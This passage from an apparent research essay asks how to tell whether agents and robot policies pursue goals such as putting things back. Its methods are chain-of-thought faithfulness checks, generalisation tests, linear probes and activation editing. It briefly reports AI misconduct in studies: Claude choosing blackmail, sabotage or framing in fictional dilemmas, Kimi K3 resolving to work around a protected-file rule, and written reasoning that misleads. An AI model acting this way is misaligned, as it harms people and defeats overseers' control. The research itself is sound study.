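Terra's description shows why we can't simply ask an agent whether it was trying to put things back. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text is good evidence only if the action depends on it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) states that written reasoning is a faithful explanation only if it includes all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision.

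Models often fail to meet this standard. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models trained with reinforcement learning to reason mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. It also argues that how much the written reasoning affects the answer depends on the task's difficulty. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), models trained to reason are more faithful than other models, but faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A result from difficult maths problems may therefore be weak evidence of why an agent renamed a file.

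Gloaguen and colleagues used a language model to classify what agents did in their bug-fixing runs. They gave the model only the agents' commands and the results, because the agents' written reasoning misled it.

Experimenters can test whether a stated reason matters by returning to a chosen point in a model's reasoning and generating the rest many times, as Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) do in *Thought Branches*. Suppose an agent writes "I should leave this folder as I found it" and then restores a file. We could restart it just before that sentence and keep only the continuations in which it doesn't express the same thought. If it restores the file in 70% of runs with the sentence and 68% without it, the stated reason made little difference. If the rate without it is only 15%, the reason probably mattered.

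Deleting the sentence by hand would be simpler, but the model might write it again later. Macar and colleagues also found that editing a model's reasoning by hand had smaller and less stable effects on its decisions than selecting from text the model had generated itself.

Even a reason that affects the action may not reveal a stable goal. In one of Lim and Neo's sessions, Kimi K3 called the rule against editing a protected file "a hard constraint", but then treated the rule mainly as an obstacle and concluded that it needed to work around it.

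### How far a good habit spreads

Another way to find out what an agent has learned is to train it in one kind of situation and test it in a very different one. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied Claude's ethical behaviour this way. They tested it on fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

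The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar dilemma and behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. Adding thoughtful reasoning about values to the examples reduced it to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people about their own dilemmas worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on these conversations also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour.

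The details of the advice affected the rate, which was 19% when the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Direct training on the dilemmas could hide a problem. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

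None of these tests involved putting things back, but researchers could use the same design to study that. They could train one agent on examples of restoring files that it had moved, and another on examples that also explain why people want their things left as they were. Then they could test both agents on changes absent from training, such as changes to file protections, account settings and calendar entries. If the first agent restored only moved files, it would have learned a narrow habit. If the second also protected a file again after editing it, its behaviour would be much closer to what we expect from a goal of keeping things as they were.

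Broad behaviour would still not prove that the agent had this goal. It might have learned how a considerate assistant generally behaves, and act that way without representing the earlier state of anything. What an agent learns from examples can also depend on what it learned before. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training, and found that the models could end up with different values. Two agents could therefore learn from the same restored files and still differ in whether they would protect a file again.

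## Evidence from inside the network

An experimenter often can't tell from behaviour alone whether a policy represents how things were before, but with access to the network, they can look for such a representation and try changing it.

A network turns its inputs into actions through many intermediate numbers, called activations. If a robot's policy represents where a sheet of paper was at the start of a run, the activations must contain that information when the robot picks the paper up again.

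### Information that a network has and information that it uses

Finding information in the activations doesn't show that the policy acts on it. A network that processes camera images often carries the colour of the wall through several layers, so an experimenter could read the colour out even if the robot would behave identically in a room with walls of a different colour.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five vision-language-action models. A simple classifier could tell from a model's activations what kind of instruction it had received, with over 99% accuracy. But on one set of simulated tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of runs with a blank instruction, compared with 100% with the correct one. The model could tell what to do from the scene, so it hardly needed the instruction. On another set, where the scene left the task unclear, a blank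 instruction cut its success from 98% to 12%. Whether a model relies on information in its activations can therefore depend on the situation.

### How to read and edit activations

A probe is a small model that predicts some quantity from a network's activations. Let $h$ be the list of activations at one layer and $z$ the paper's original position. A linear probe estimates the position as

$$\hat{z} = Wh + b$$

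The experimenter records many runs, along with the true position in each, and chooses the $W$ and $b$ that minimize the average squared error. The probe is then tested on new runs. It should be simple, because a powerful probe might compute the position itself from other information in the activations. For the same reason, it should do better than a similar probe given only the network's input.

To find out whether the network uses the estimate, the experimenter changes the activations so that the probe reads a different position, $z^*$. The smallest change that does this is

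$$h' = h + W^\top (WW^\top)^{-1}(z^* - \hat{z})$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the probe estimates the paper's distance from the table's edge in centimetres as $3h_1 + 4h_2$. If the activations are 2 and 1, the estimate is 10 cm. The experimenter changes them to 3.2 and 2.6, which raises the estimate to 20 cm, then runs the rest of the network as usual and watches whether the robot acts as though the paper had started at 20 cm.

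*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies linear probes and additive edits to robot models. These require little enough computation to run while the robot is moving.

Another method, activation patching, needs no probe. The experimenter copies some activations from one run into a second run that differs in only one way, such as where the paper started.

### The maze and the cheese

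Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) provide an early example of both steps in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. The team inspected these grids and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in those channels with ones from other mazes. At the point where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, its preferred move changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the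 same place.

Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value could also redirect the network. The network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though it was hard to steer to places far from its usual route to the corner.

Moving the real cheese redirected the network more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also carry information about the cheese. The channels may represent a goal, or they may only represent where the cheese is, in which case the edit may work by making the network respond as if it saw cheese there. Either way, the policy uses an internal representation of a location to choose its route. The edited-location test below checks for this in a robot.

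### Plans in a puzzle game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can make a level impossible to solve, so planning ahead is very useful. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planner or a model of the game.

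One set of probes was trained to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Another set was trained to predict the agent's own route. Each probe used only the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer and had five possible outputs (four directions and "never"), for a total of 160 parameters. These probes did far better than probes given only the board.

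Together, the predictions for all squares formed a plan, which often grew backwards from the targets and forwards from the boxes. When the team made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plan became more accurate, although nothing on the board had changed.

Bush and colleagues then edited the plan in levels that had a short and a long route to the solution. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

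| Edit to the third layer | Probe directions | Random directions of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way round | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way round | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent uses its internal plan, because an edit that merely confused the agent would rarely produce a complete solution by the intended route. The random edits that changed the agent's walking route did surprisingly well on average, but their results varied widely (standard deviation 37.9 percentage points), so experimenters should try several random edits rather than one.

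Sokoban strongly rewards planning. A robot that learns by copying people has less need to plan, and we can't assume that its network contains anything similar.

### What the coin-seeking agent responded to

jbkjr and Langosco studied a CoinRun agent that ran past a coin researchers had moved. They used attribution, which estimates how much each part of an image contributes to one of a network's outputs. The coin seemed to raise the network's estimate of future reward in the original levels, but generally not in levels with a moved coin.

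An experimenter who had looked only at the original levels might have concluded that the agent valued coins. To check, the team moved the coins and tested the network in which the earlier study had found this positive attribution, and that network ignored the coins too.

This result has two limitations. First, the agent doesn't use its estimate of future reward to choose actions, so the estimate can respond to something that has no effect on where the agent goes. Second, as Jacob Hilton points out in a comment, the team used the levels with moved coins both to select the most important features and to measure the coin's contribution. A coin feature with a weaker effect might not have been selected.

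### Steering robots

Researchers have edited the activations of robot models since at least 2025, mostly to change how a robot moves. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for neurons associated with words such as "slow" and "low" and fixed their activations at a chosen value. In simulation, fixing the "fast" neurons produced 27.73% more movement on average than fixing the "slow" ones. On a real arm, the "low" edit lowered the path. The "slow" edit made the model propose smaller movements, but the arm did not carry them out. The "high" and "fast" edits made little difference.

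Changing what a robot aims for seems harder. In an experiment from *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), steering a policy towards or away from a particular mug changed its path and pace, but the policy still went to the white mug it had to handle first. However, Grant and colleagues cite two studies in which edits changed which object π0.5 chose.

In their main experiment, they recorded the activations of π0.5 during one task and inserted them at every step while the model attempted another. In simulation, the model's movements followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. They repeated this on a real arm with two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. The arm switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, while random edits of the same size caused a switch in 1 of 48 runs.

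The team then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old location, even when its gripper closed on empty air. Grant and colleagues conclude that the model has learned movements tied to fixed coordinates.

This conclusion may be too strong. The experiment replaced the activations in layers 16 and 17 of the 18-layer part of the model that generates movements. If the layers are numbered from zero, these are the last two, so the edit replaced nearly everything that determines what the arm does next. An arm that receives recorded commands will go to the recorded place. Without the edit, the same policy went to the object's new position.

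Another result is more informative about goals. In four of the five models, an edit to the part that processes images and language made the model choose the right task without an instruction. Random edits and edits from the wrong task did not have this effect. The edit affects which task the robot attempts, while the rest of the network still computes the movements.

### The edited-location test

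We can design a similar test for the robot that puts the paper back. With only one bowl, the paper's original place is also the obvious place to put it, so we use two identical bowls, one covered with paper. The user asks for a block in each. After the robot places the blocks, both bowls are open and contain a block, and the paper lies on the table. Only information from earlier in the run shows which bowl the paper came from.

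1. **Train two probes**, one for the paper's original place and one for where it is now. The training data should come from after the robot has removed the paper, with the paper lying in many different places. While the paper is still on its bowl, the two places are the same, and a probe could not separate them.
2. **Check for other clues.** The probe for the original place should do better than one that sees only the latest image. Otherwise it may be relying on something like the position of the arm.
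3. **Edit the original place** so that the probe reads the other bowl. The probe for the current place should still give the right answer, or the robot may reach for the paper in the wrong spot.
4. **Repeat the edit at every step** until the robot lets go of the paper. A model such as GEN-1.5 still has the earlier images in its 30-second window, and could otherwise recover the true location from them.
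5. **Compare with other edits.** Some should be random changes of the same size. Others should leave the estimate at the correct bowl.

A robot with the goal of restoring the earlier arrangement should put the paper on the other bowl. To do this, its policy must represent the paper's original and current places and have some way to compare them. A habit triggered by a loose sheet of paper only requires the network to detect the sheet near an open container and start a covering movement, so editing the network's representation of the original place should make no difference.

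The experimenters can also edit the network's representation of the paper's original location to match its current location, so that the network no longer represents anything as out of place.

| What the policy has learned | Original place edited to the other bowl | Original place edited to where the paper is now |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of restoring the earlier arrangement | Covers the other bowl | Leaves the paper alone |
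| Goal of having a covered bowl | Covers either bowl, as before | Covers a bowl |
| Habit triggered by a loose sheet | Covers either bowl, as before | Covers a bowl |
| Habit of carrying loose things to a stored place | Covers the other bowl | May pick the paper up and put it straight down |

The test can't distinguish a goal of having a covered bowl from a habit triggered by a loose sheet, because neither depends on the original place. To tell them apart, the experimenters would need different edits, such as one that makes the network respond as if a bowl were already covered.

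Suppose that, without any edit to the estimate, the robot returns the paper to its original bowl in 48 of 60 runs and puts it on the other bowl in 6. If editing the estimate raises the count for the other bowl to 39, and random edits raise it only to 9, the policy is very probably using the estimate. If editing the estimate instead makes the robot drop the paper on the table in most runs, the edit has probably just disrupted the network.

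A positive result would show that the policy represents the paper's original place and uses it to decide where the paper goes. This would be better evidence of a goal representation than any number of videos. But the last row of the table shows that a fairly simple habit could also use a stored place. The goal explanation would be more convincing if the robot still reached the edited place when something blocked its usual path, and if the same kind of edit worked for books and chairs.

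A negative result is harder to interpret. If no probe can find the original place, the network may not represent it, or may represent it in a form that a linear probe misses. If a probe finds it but editing it doesn't change the policy's behavior, the network may not use that information, or may have another copy elsewhere.

To narrow this down, the experimenters can replace the early images in the model's window with images of the paper on the other bowl. This is like moving the real cheese in the maze. If the new images change where the policy puts the paper but the edit doesn't, the edit has missed part of the representation. If neither has any effect, the policy probably isn't using the original place.

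### Can we trust the edits?

Critics object that probes can find information the network doesn't use, as the blank instructions showed. The edit is meant to address this problem, but it may push the network into a state that would never occur naturally.

*μVLA* (2026) describes a robot model with a small internal memory that it updates at every step. In one simulated task, the model has to return an object to its original place, which is no longer marked. It succeeded in 99% of runs. Success fell to 21% when the researchers replaced the memory with random noise, and to 0% when they set it to zero. But comparable models with no memory succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs, so losing the record of the object's original place can't explain the whole fall. The noise may also have disrupted parts of the network that had come to depend on a normal memory state.

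Even a small error in a network's activations can sharply reduce a robot's success rate. Grant and colleagues replaced some of π0.5's activations with approximations that captured over 95% of their variation but averaged out differences between positions in the action sequence. Average success across four sets of simulated tasks fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that fixed edits force a trade-off between steering a robot and letting it complete its task. It addresses this by continually adjusting the strength of the edit as the robot moves.

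Redirection is much better evidence than a fall in success, because a disrupted network usually fails and is unlikely to place a sheet of paper neatly on the one bowl the experimenter has chosen. Patching also strengthens the evidence, because the copied activations come from a real run.

A goal may also be spread over many parts of a network. When Grant and colleagues removed single features from robot models, the removal had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the model. An edit to one layer could easily fail for the same reason. Experimenters can instead edit several layers at once, or patch everything that carries information from earlier in the run. But the more they replace, the closer they come to controlling the arm directly, as in Grant and colleagues' experiment. They can guard against this by patching from runs in which the arm or the bowls were in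 different positions. Copied movements would then miss the bowl, but a copied location relative to the bowls could still guide the robot to the right one.

### Has anyone run this test?

Nobody seems to have published such a test on a policy that restores things without being told to. Research on the internals of robot models has focused on speed, height, choice of object and the effect of instructions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), for example, traces how π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 respond to changes in wording.

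*μVLA* comes closest. It reports that disrupting a model's memory while the model was returning an object changed its behaviour, and that the memory changed sharply when the model switched to the return phase of the task. But it does not report decoding the object's original location or editing it to a different one.

*MIKASA-Robo-MMM* (Volovikov, Nurtayev and colleagues, 2026) includes a harder version of the task, in which a simulated robot must move a cup from a kitchen counter to a tray and then put it back, with nothing marking where the cup stood. The best policy succeeded in 34 of 100 trials, compared with 7 for a model without memory. Some failures may come from clumsy handling rather than poor memory, but at that success rate, many edited runs would end with the cup in the wrong place regardless of the edit.

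The test would be much easier on a system with a readable memory. *Where Memory Belongs* (Dieudonné et al., 2026) describes a robot that keeps a record of objects and their locations outside the policy network. An experimenter could change the cup's location in that record. If the robot then took the cup to the new location, we would know that it uses its record. But its designers built the record for that purpose, so we would learn little about what networks learn by themselves.

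The cup task and the *μVLA* task both require putting the object back. To study unrequested restoration, experimenters could give a robot trained on the cup task only the first half of the instruction, to move the cup to the tray. If the robot still put the cup back, they could edit the network's representation of the cup's original location and see where the robot put the cup.
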